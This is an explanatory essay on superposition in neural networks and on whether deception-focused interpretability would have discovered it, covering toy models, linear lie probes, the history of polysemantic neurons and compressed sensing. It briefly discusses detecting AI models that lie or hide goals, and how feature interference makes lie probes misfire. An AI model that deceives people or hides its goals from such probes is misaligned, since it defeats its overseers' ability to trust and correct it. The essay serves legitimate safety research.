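# Would interpretability research aimed only at deception have had to discover superposition?

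## Superposition, linear probes and what "forced to discover" means

A neural network layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. The idea comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers arrived at it after studying individual neurons in vision networks and finding some that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Many people now study the inside of language models more narrowly, to catch models that lie, conceal something or pursue goals their developers never intended. A standard tool for this, the linear probe, often works for people who give superposition no thought, so it is unclear whether they would ever have discovered it.

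### Activations, features and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. Its length, d, is the layer's number of dimensions, and is in the thousands in large language models. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Some layers then apply a simple non-linear function to each number, or coordinate, separately. This function is typically the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the function acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinates are special directions in these layers, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for them. In other places, such as the residual stream (the running total to which a language model's layers add their outputs), nothing distinguishes the coordinates from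 any other direction.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a statement being false. Elhage and colleagues considered three versions of this definition: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, under which a feature must predict the presence of a concept and also affect the network's behaviour when someone manipulates the feature. This matters for lie detection because a detector may pick up a property that the network does not use.

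A direction is a vector in the space of activations. A network represents a feature linearly if the feature's strength is the amount of one direction present in the activation vector. With m features of strengths $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the activation vector is then

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_m w_m .$$

A well-known example of linear representation is the arithmetic of word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A network may need a lot of non-linear computation to work out whether a text has a given property; only the way the layer stores the result is linear. Researchers haven't settled how much of a network stores information this way. Barez and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that linear features are the best description of every concept from the weak claim that they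 work for some. They find support for the weak claim and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one.

### Five features in two dimensions

If two features have orthogonal directions (directions at right angles), the amount of one has no effect on the reading of the other. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a network with more than d features must drop some or let their directions overlap.

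Elhage and colleagues show the choice in a small example, with five features of unequal importance and a layer of two dimensions. When the features were always present, the trained network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These cases differ in sparsity. Features are sparse when only a few of the m possible features (k of them) are active on any one input.

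The table labels the pentagon's five features with invented properties. The features' directions are 72 degrees apart, and the two coordinates are the activations of two neurons. Each row shows the activation vector when only that property is present, at strength 1. The last column shows the vector's component along the "statement is false" direction.

| Property present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for "false" |
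|---|---|---|---|
| Text is in French | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Statement is false | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Text mentions a dog | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Text is computer code | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| Text is a poem | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 |

Anyone who reads this layer one neuron at a time will be puzzled, because neither neuron responds to only one subject. Neuron 1 is highly active for French and somewhat active for false statements and poems. Neuron 2 is highly active for false statements and dogs.

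The last column shows interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another because their directions overlap. A French text scores 0.31 for falsehood although nothing in it is false. A threshold of 0.5 removes the problem as long as only one property is present at a time. But if a French text mentions a dog, the two vectors add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly the vector of a false statement at strength 0.62, so the detector raises an alarm. No detector reading this layer's output can distinguish the two cases, because the output is the same in both. The detector also misses a false statement inside computer code, which scores only 0.19.

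Sparsity makes this tolerable. If French and dogs each appear independently in one input out of ten, they appear together in one out of a hundred, compared with one out of four if each appears in half the inputs.

A two-dimensional example also exaggerates the overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical lower limit on the worst overlap among m directions of equal length in d dimensions, which is $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$. For five directions in two dimensions the limit is 0.61, and the pentagon's worst overlap is 0.81. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions the limit is about 0.015. Actual arrangements need not reach this limit, and small errors from many active features still add up. The relevant case is therefore the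 one described in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

Definitions of superposition vary slightly. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) counts any two features whose directions overlap as being in superposition. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder (a procedure for reading feature strengths back out of the activation vector) recover each feature to a stated accuracy. This requirement links superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries. The core of the usual definition is that there are more features than dimensions, and this is the part at issue in the question of discovery.

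### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation for this observation. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several. But finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition, because neurons can become polysemantic in at least three other ways.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition if the feature directions are simply rotated away from the neuron axes. Take two features at right angles in two dimensions, and turn both directions by 45 degrees. Shi and colleagues point out that each neuron now responds to both features, yet the directions are still orthogonal and don't interfere, and reversing the rotation lines each feature up with one neuron again. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists this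 as the trivial scenario, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats overlapping directions as only one of several causes of polysemanticity. Training can leave features off the axes even though the ReLU rewards alignment. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. In these networks, random starting weights could attach several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity then kept them together.

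A neuron can also serve two unrelated features through non-linear representation. The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of a neuron whose small positive values mean "cat" and whose large ones mean "dog". The usual account of superposition does not apply here, because neither feature corresponds to an amount along a direction.

The remaining possibility is a compositional code with no meaningful features. For example, a network could memorise a thousand names and number them in binary, with ten neurons holding the ten digits. Each neuron would be on for about half the names, and those names would have nothing else in common. Ten digits fit in ten dimensions, so they would not have to share any. Such a code is conceivable, but the known constructions require a numerical precision that training is unlikely to produce.

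Researchers may also see patterns that mean little. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Bolukbasi and others that the inputs which most activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those which most activate a trained neuron. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network each explanation accounts for. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, but Barez and colleagues still describe it as a hypothesis in large language models. "Discovering superposition" therefore means proposing the explanation and showing that networks can work that way, not proving that it accounts for the neurons of any particular large model.

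### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation vector by a weighted sum. To build one for false statements, a researcher collects statements labeled true or false, runs them through the network and records the activation vector h for each. A fitting procedure then finds weights v and a constant b that make the score $v \cdot h + b$ high for false statements and low for true ones. In the five-feature example, weights of 0.31 and 0.95 would produce the last column of the table. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case (here, a false statement) above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

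*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term "probe" for a tool that shows what information each layer of a network makes available. Barez and colleagues describe how language researchers began using probing classifiers around the same time to test whether layers held syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. In each case, the researcher must name the property beforehand. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes to find security flaws in code, likewise notes that a probe trains on data characteristics that somebody has defined in advance.

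A probe's user needs the network to represent one property in a form that a weighted sum can read. Using the probe doesn't require knowing how many other properties share the layer. A good score is therefore evidence that the network represents that property linearly, but, as Shi and colleagues note, it doesn't establish superposition. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite activation vectors as sparse combinations of many directions, usually far more than d. They are a form of dictionary learning, and a main reason for applying them to language models was the hope of undoing superposition.

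### The counterfactual and its four claims

Deception-focused interpretability studies a model's internals only to detect lies, concealment or hidden goals. Barez and colleagues list intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal among the cases where behavioural tests are least adequate, which is a reason to look inside the model for them.

The counterfactual changes only how interpretability researchers choose their projects. They take one up only if they expect it to help against deception or hidden goals, so none of them studies a vision network just to learn how it recognises a dog. They may still read work from other fields and discover things by accident in their own. The same networks exist each year, the researchers have the same skills and computers, and mathematics, neuroscience and research on word meaning go on as they did.

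"They would have been forced to discover superposition" then bundles together four claims:

1. They would have noticed polysemantic neurons.
2. They would have proposed superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions.
3. Their own task would have failed without the idea.
4. They would have built a quantitative theory of it: how sparse features must be before a network stores them this way, how much interference results, and how many a layer of d dimensions can hold.

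The answer may differ for noticing polysemantic neurons, proposing superposition, and demonstrating and explaining it. Researchers have to look at single neurons to notice that some are polysemantic, whereas a linear probe's weights cover all the coordinates together. Researchers who do notice may still reach a different conclusion. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which appeared two months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, discusses the same puzzling neurons but doubts that linear directions could get around the non-linearity of networks. It also traces the possibility of neurons that respond to several features back to Geoffrey Hinton in 1981, decades before anyone demonstrated superposition in a trained network. Researchers can also propose superposition without studying individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in Anthropic's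 model Claude 3 Sonnet, finds the modern notion already present in early studies of embeddings, where individual coordinates have no special status. Proposing superposition is also different from having a theory of it. *Toy Models of Superposition* credits earlier papers with the hypothesis and presents the demonstration and an account of when superposition happens as its own contributions.

The claim about failure differs because it concerns the task, not the people. A probe may work well in a layer full of superposition, or it may fail because of interference while its builder blames the training data and collects more. The answer may also depend on whether the researcher is fitting a probe to labelled lies, repairing a probe that fails on new data, or searching for a goal that nobody has named, with no labels to fit. Experiments on present models can show how far researchers can get with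 each task without the idea of superposition. They cannot show what the researchers would have noticed, proposed or built, and the only evidence for that is the record of what people with similar aims did with similar tools.

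## How work on vision networks led to polysemantic neurons and then to superposition

The discovery of superposition took about five years. In 2017, researchers noticed a neuron in an image classifier that responded to unrelated things. In 2020, a group at OpenAI proposed superposition to explain such neurons, and in 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can use superposition. Chris Olah took part in all three projects, but the researchers had different reasons for doing each one.

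### A check on a visualisation method

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a vision network that sorts photographs into categories. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article by Olah and others, describes how to find out what its neurons respond to. The procedure starts from an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to make a chosen neuron more active, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. The resulting image shows what drives the neuron. Searching through photographs is less reliable, because it also turns up things that merely tend to appear alongside the cause.

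A single image can still mislead, because a neuron may respond to several kinds of input and the procedure usually finds only one. Olah and his co-authors therefore generated several images at once and penalised similarity between them. For one neuron, a single image looked like the top of a dog's head, but the varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur. Photographs broadly supported this, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

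Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55) gave a stranger result. Its varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and his co-authors took this as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, but they did not explain why a neuron would respond to such a mixture. They also had little to replace neurons with. Earlier studies disagreed about whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions. In their own experience, random directions often looked meaningful, though less often than neurons did, and they wrote that they had almost no clue how to choose good directions.

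Researchers found the odd neuron, 4e:55, while checking whether a visualisation tool showed everything a neuron responds to. The project did not depend on explaining it. The images for 4e:55 were a good visualisation, and work on better ones could continue without a theory of why these images looked the way they did.

### Reading the weights between neurons

The need to explain such neurons came from a more ambitious project. In 2018 Olah began trying to work out how neurons compute their responses from the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each neuron in one layer excites or inhibits each neuron in the next. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented the results, which were based on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons.

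The aim was to reverse engineer the network, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk from the same year, Olah divided the task into understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a weight means little to someone who doesn't know what the neurons it connects detect. Once both neurons are understood, the weights can be easy to read. For example, the weights into one car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 show that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Olah reported that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

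Polysemantic neurons interfere with the second step. Suppose a neuron that responds to both wheels and whiskers has a positive weight to 4e:55. The network may be using this weight to recognise cars by their wheels, cats by their whiskers, or both, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

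Anyone who treats the neuron as the basic unit and tries to read the weights between neurons will therefore run into polysemantic neurons quickly. Ignoring them doesn't help much, because they feed into the next layer and obscure how even easily interpreted neurons work. A researcher who only wants to know what a particular neuron detects has much less need to deal with them.

Working on a vision network also helped the team. Enough neurons in InceptionV1 had a single clear meaning that the others looked like exceptions, and Elhage and colleagues later described superposition as a hypothesis that arose to explain them. They also reported that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Researchers who began with language models might have concluded that single neurons were not worth interpreting and investigated no further.

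### The car circuit

Some neurons respond to varied inputs because the inputs have something in common, and Olah and colleagues had to rule out this explanation before treating 4e:55 as a puzzle. For instance, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to dog heads facing in either direction by combining the outputs of separate left-facing and right-facing detectors. The visualisations of 4e:55 showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no sign of a subtle shape or other property common to all three. This is a judgement by people looking at pictures, and the 2017 description of the same neuron had foxes in place of cat legs, but either mixture is hard to explain by a shared property.

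The more informative evidence was a case that the team could follow from one layer to the next. The car neuron that responds to windows and wheels is in layer mixed4c and detects cars quite cleanly. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than keeping it in a single neuron.

This rules out a second ordinary explanation, that the network never learned to separate cars from dogs, because it had separated them before mixing them again. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they do not appear together. In a footnote, the researchers explained that features can be packed this way because high-dimensional spaces have many almost orthogonal directions.

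The idea that a later layer could separate the mixture also fitted earlier thinking. According to Elhage and colleagues, people who studied polysemantic neurons had naturally supposed that the activity of other neurons resolves the ambiguity. For example, if 4e:55 and several cat neurons are active, the network can treat the input as a cat. A feature then corresponds to a pattern over many neurons, or a direction, and the remaining question is how many such directions a layer holds.

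The car circuit isn't enough to answer that question, because a layer with no more features than neurons could also spread its car feature over dog neurons if its feature directions were rotated away from the neuron axes. Olah and colleagues did not count the layer's features, and they said they believed the network spreads the car feature this way to save neurons. In his talk that year, Olah still listed the cause of polysemanticity as an open question. He also asked whether networks contain features that nobody sees because they are only ever small parts of many neurons.

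### A network with known features

Testing the hypothesis in InceptionV1 was difficult because nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare with the neurons. Elhage and colleagues got around this by inventing the features. They generated artificial inputs, each a list x of m feature strengths. Every feature was absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a network to compress the list into d numbers, with d smaller than m, and to reconstruct it:

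$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, so h is the same weighted sum of directions as in the formula for linear representation. Multiplying h by $W^{\top}$ takes a reading along each direction. The network then adds a constant $b_i$ to each reading and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

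$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Elhage and colleagues compared this network with one that lacked the final ReLU. The purely linear network always kept the d most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. For a closely related linear problem, the loss has approximately the form

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-|w_i|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2 .$$

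The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference, which grows with any overlap between directions, positive or negative. In a linear network, this loss always cancels the gain from storing an extra feature.

The ReLU makes part of the interference harmless. If feature i is the only one present, at strength 1, the loss on feature j becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap now adds no loss, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. A negative constant $b_j$ can do the same for a small positive overlap.

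For example, in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each feature gives its two neighbours a false reading of 0.31 when the directions have length 1. If the directions instead have length 1.20 and every constant is −0.45, a feature present alone at strength 1 gives 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 for itself and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for its neighbours. The negative readings of the other two features also become zero. However, weak features are read too low, and one present at strength 0.5 comes out at only about 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found similar adjustments in their trained networks, which had slightly negative constants and longer directions to compensate.

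### Sparsity and sharp transitions

These cancellations work best when features appear one at a time, which is why sparsity matters. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance, and saw much the same progression as in the five-feature example. The less important features entered superposition first, and eventually all of them did. A larger network with 20 dimensions and 80 features behaved similarly.

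The switch from one arrangement to another can be sudden. A network might have a single dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability $p = 1 - S$. It could store the first feature and always output the average value of the second, for an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store both, in opposite directions. There is then no loss when only one is present, but they partly cancel when both are, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$. Storing both becomes better once $p$ falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. If these were the only two options, the best weight for the second feature would jump from 0 to −1 at that point.

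Elhage and colleagues tested this case by varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They trained ten networks for each combination. The second feature was either not represented, shared a dimension with the first, or had its own dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. The team called this a phase change and confirmed in a simplified theoretical version that the best arrangement changes discontinuously.

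This theory grew out of an observation about neurons, which matters most for the question of discovery. It predicts that a network will give common and important features their own dimensions and pack rare ones together. Researchers had already seen such a mixture in InceptionV1, which has both clean and polysemantic neurons.

### Computing with shared neurons

The first toy network only stores features and has no special coordinates, so it contains no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs ranging from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one ReLU neuron can handle positive inputs and another can handle negative ones. A network that gives each feature its own neurons thus needs two per feature, but this one had 100 features and only 40 neurons.

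| Probability that a feature is present | What the 40 neurons did |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Each served a single feature |
| 0.3 | Each still served a single feature |
| 0.1 | A few became slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number became highly polysemantic |
| 0.01 | The number of polysemantic neurons grew |
| 0.001 | All were highly polysemantic |

When features were sparse, the network computed useful approximations for more features than it could have handled by giving each feature its own neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers had already seen this in language models, where a neuron that seems to respond to one thing at its strongest activations often responds more weakly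 to other things.

The experiment supports the idea that a network can behave like a noisy version of a larger one in which every feature has its own neurons. But absolute value is a very simple calculation that treats each feature separately. Elhage and colleagues left open which other calculations a network can do in superposition.

### Evidence since 2022

Outside researchers, including people at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, soon repeated the basic experiments, and Elhage and colleagues published their comments with the revised paper. Some also corrected details. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the constants. He found another arrangement in which two important, frequently present features get similar directions instead of opposite ones. He also found that the best weights sometimes change gradually, so not every boundary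 is sharp. Redwood's researchers found that the boundaries look quite different when other functions replace the ReLU.

Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition from a competitive model would greatly reduce its performance. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer then found ways to train toy networks, including ones with many more neurons, so that each neuron served one feature. They suggested that, at least in some limits, avoiding superposition may not reduce performance. This result is relevant to whether superposition is inevitable, but it again comes from toy networks.

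The original evidence for superposition in real models was that the theory fitted what researchers had already seen. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, which detect more specific and therefore rarer things. Neurons in the first neuron layers of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) are often extremely polysemantic. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk given after the toy-model paper, Olah attributed this difference between vision and language models to sparsity. A single photograph may contain many vertical edges, whereas text hardly ever mentions a particular little-known person. He still described the evidence for superposition in large models as only suggestive.

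Superposition would produce these patterns, but the other causes of polysemantic neurons could also contribute to them. A polysemantic neuron in a real model is therefore weaker evidence of superposition than it may have seemed in 2020.

Sparse autoencoders are a more direct approach because they look for feature directions in a real model's activations. Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet applied them to a large language model. However, when a sparse autoencoder finds more directions than the activations have dimensions, the result is not an independent count of features, because the researcher chooses how many directions it may learn. Elhage and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty and listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions. Work since 2022 has confirmed that networks can store and use features in superposition and has refined the conditions under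 which they do. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and this work has not established how much of their behaviour depends on it.

The toy networks arranged features in pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be partly a peculiarity of their setup. They were more confident that superposition itself, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, would carry over to real networks.

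### What the researchers said they wanted

Elhage and colleagues gave both safety and scientific reasons for studying superposition. They wrote that much of their interest was practical. They wanted a way to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and thought that a full list of its features would help. They also warned that someone worried about manipulation might simply check whether an input's activation vector points in a similar direction to those of known deceptive examples. Overlapping feature directions could make unrelated inputs look similar. But they also started the project to understand why some neurons in larger models have clean meanings.

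The earlier publications put more weight on understanding for its own sake. *Feature Visualization* opens by stating a general need to make neural networks interpretable to humans, and the 2017 Google Research blog post announcing it, also titled *Feature Visualization*, asks whether readers have ever wondered what goes on inside such networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared their work to the use of early microscopes and argued for treating interpretability as a natural science. Neither *Zoom In* nor Olah's slides from that year, which present the goal as reverse engineering, mention deception.

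*Zoom In* may not state every reason for the work behind it. Four months before it came out, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) described Olah's thinking about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post, discussed it at length with Olah but presented it as his own interpretation. The post also credits the influence of colleagues on the Clarity team, the OpenAI group behind *Zoom In*. So Olah was already discussing the safety of advanced AI while the team was studying car and dog detectors.

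Curiosity remained important after safety became an explicit goal. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared neural networks to an alien organism whose abilities everybody would rush to understand. In his later talk, he hoped that interpretability might one day show that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing, but said that his strongest emotional motivation was the beauty of the structure inside networks.

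The 2022 paper is therefore good evidence that researchers who worry about deception can choose to study superposition. It is weaker evidence that they would have discovered it on their own, because Elhage and colleagues already knew about the hypothesis and polysemantic neurons, largely from people who had studied a vision network neuron by neuron. Concern about safety may have partly motivated the vision work too, but a rule that allowed only projects with a direct use against deception would probably have excluded it.

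## What compressed sensing, sparse coding and word-sense research had already supplied

Elhage and colleagues built on older work about storing many things in few dimensions, which came from mathematics, neuroscience and research on word meaning. That work would still have existed if interpretability research had aimed only at deception, so researchers could have borrowed much of the idea of superposition instead of discovering it.

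### Room for many nearly orthogonal directions

*A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them lies between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, any angle from about 84 to 96 degrees qualifies. For vectors of length 1, this cosine equals the overlap that causes interference.

*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering in 1993 that high-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors. Their lower bound, as *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives it, is $e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ vectors in d dimensions. With ε = 0.1, this is about 780 million for a model with 4,096 dimensions and about 5 × 10²⁶ for GPT-3, which has 12,288. In 768 dimensions, the size of several smaller language models, the bound is weak: it guarantees only 46 vectors,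 although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. Luisto notes that the standard results tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, and uses simulations instead.

Nearly orthogonal directions are also easy to find, because random ones will do. If each coordinate of two d-dimensional vectors is randomly $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, their dot product is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be $+1/d$ or $-1/d$. These terms mostly cancel, typically leaving about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) shows that even exponentially many random vectors are very likely to be nearly orthogonal to one another.

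Researchers soon used this fact in random indexing, a method that gives each item, such as a word, its own random vector. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) describes how a system can memorise a set of items by adding their vectors. The sum of 40 such vectors in 4,096 dimensions gives a reading of roughly 1 along any of the 40, and typically around 0.1 along another random vector. The sum has the same form as an activation vector in superposition, except that a person chose the directions and has a list of them.

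We can't infer from the geometry whether a trained network uses this room. Luisto measured the cosines between pairs of input embeddings in several language models. These embeddings are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before considering context. The average was 0.27 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for one version of BERT, so most pairs of tokens were not close to orthogonal. This doesn't count against superposition, because each token's vector may combine many feature directions, as Luisto suggests. But we can't simply read those directions off the embeddings.

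### Recovering a sparse signal from few measurements

Superposition is only useful if the stored features can be read back. Compressed sensing deals with this problem, though it began with images. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candès, Romberg and Tao (2004) considered a medical scanner that records only part of the information in an image. They took a standard test image and kept 22 radial lines of its Fourier transform (a description of the image as a sum of waves), with 512 samples per line. A common reconstruction method filled in the missing values with zeros and produced a badly distorted picture. When they looked for the simplest image that fitted the samples, they recovered the original exactly.

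In *Compressed Sensing* (2006), Donoho asked why we collect so much data when compression then throws most of it away. He proposed taking only a few measurements, each mixing all parts of the signal, and called them "holographic". The activity of a neuron in a layer with superposition is a similar mixture.

The problem can be written with the same equation as the first toy network, $h = Wx$, with the signal of length m as x and the d measurements as h. Infinitely many lists x produce the same h. Sparsity helps to choose between them, and the usual method is $\ell_1$ minimisation, which picks the list with the smallest total of absolute values:

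$$\min_{x'} \sum_i |x'_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wx' = h .$$

The classical theorem, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate in terms of features, is that there is a matrix W with

$$d \leq C\, k \log(m/k)$$

for which this method exactly recovers every x with at most k non-zero entries. C is a constant and the logarithm is the natural one. Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, explain that a random W works with overwhelming probability once d reaches this size.

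Suppose a model has m = 1,000,000 possible features and k = 10 of them are active. Then m/k is 100,000, its natural logarithm is about 11.5, and k log(m/k) is about 115. About 115 numbers, times a constant factor, are therefore enough to record which ten features are active and how strongly. Large language models have thousands of dimensions per layer.

The constant need not be large. In one of Candès and Wakin's examples, an image of a million pixels had 25,000 non-zero coefficients, and 96,000 measurements recovered it perfectly. The formula without its constant gives about 92,000. They mention a practical rule of four measurements per non-zero coefficient, which matches the formula only at about this level of sparsity. With ten active features out of a million, the formula gives 11.5 measurements per active feature.

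With the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, $\ell_1$ minimisation removes the false reading for falsehood when a text is French and has none of the other properties. It gives French a strength of 1 and everything else 0, because any other combination that produces the same vector has a larger total strength. But it gives the wrong answer when a French text mentions a dog, because the true strengths add up to 2 and falsehood alone at strength 0.62 produces the same vector.

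For recovery to be possible, two different sparse lists must never produce the same vector. Candès and Wakin describe a condition that guarantees this, the restricted isometry property. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\,|x|^2 \;\leq\; |Wx|^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\,|x|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse x, with δ well below 1. In other words, any small set of columns of W must be nearly orthogonal. If the condition holds for lists with 2k non-zero entries and δ is below about 0.41, $\ell_1$ minimisation recovers every list with k of them. Real features would probably not be perfectly sparse, and the theory allows for that. The error is then about as small as if someone had known in advance which k entries were largest and measured only those. Noise in the measurements adds an error proportional to the noise.

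The theory also limits how many features a layer can hold. Candès and Tao (2004) showed in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* that, in general, no other set of measurements can give much higher accuracy than random ones. Elhage and colleagues used lower bounds of this kind to estimate the most superposition their toy model could have, though they cautioned that the connection is not entirely straightforward. If each of m features is active with probability p, about pm are active at once, and the limit is roughly $1/(p \log(1/p))$ features per dimension, ignoring constants. This is about 4 when p is 0.1, 22 when p is 0.01 and 145 when p is 0.001. A deception researcher who borrowed this result would already have had part of a quantitative theory of superposition.

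### What the theorem leaves out

The decoder in the classical theorem needs W. Candès and Wakin point out that an engineer can design random measurements without knowing the basis in which the signal is sparse, but whoever reconstructs the signal must know it. Somebody chose a scanner's measurements and has a record of them, but training sets a neural network's feature directions, and no one has a list of the directions or the features. Someone who takes an activation vector h from a language model therefore can't run the decoder, because they don't have W.

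The theorem also doesn't show that training produces such a code, only that a suitable W exists and that random ones usually work. A network could instead drop its less important features, as the purely linear toy network does. Mathematics alone can't establish whether a language model's activations are sparse combinations of many features. In the toy-model experiments, networks learned their own W, which provided evidence about training that compressed sensing had not.

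The reading method also differs. $\ell_1$ minimisation considers all m features together and can take a lot of computation, whereas Elhage and colleagues note that their toy network has only a weighted sum and a simple non-linear function. Garg and colleagues proved that if a weighted sum must read every feature accurately, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k² instead of k. They describe the earlier mathematical results as only "suggestive" about how many features a language model can store.

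A reader of this literature in 2010 could therefore have worked out that superposition was possible and roughly how sparse the features would have to be, but would still have needed a reason to think that neural networks use it.

### Sparse coding and distributed codes

Sparse coding, which computer scientists call dictionary learning, deals with the unknown W. It starts with many vectors h and looks for one set of directions and, for each vector, a sparse list of strengths that together reproduce the data:

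$$h \approx Wx, \quad \text{with few non-zero entries in } x .$$

A typical algorithm first holds the directions fixed and finds sparse strengths for every vector. It then holds the strengths fixed and improves the directions. It repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used this idea to explain cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. They had already shown that a sparse code could account for what the simple cells there respond to in natural images. The 1997 paper examined overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements overlap, so many combinations could describe the same image. Choosing a sparse combination means using only the elements needed to describe the image. The response is then no longer a purely linear function of the image, which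 might explain the weak non-linearities that researchers had observed in these cells.

So by 1997 there was a theory of codes with more elements than dimensions, overlapping directions and sparse activity. But Olshausen and Field treated the neurons as the sparse elements and the image as the dense input. Superposition reverses this, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The neurons' activity is the dense data, and the sparse elements are features that no single neuron represents. The algorithm needs little change to work on neuron activity, but someone has to think of using it that way.

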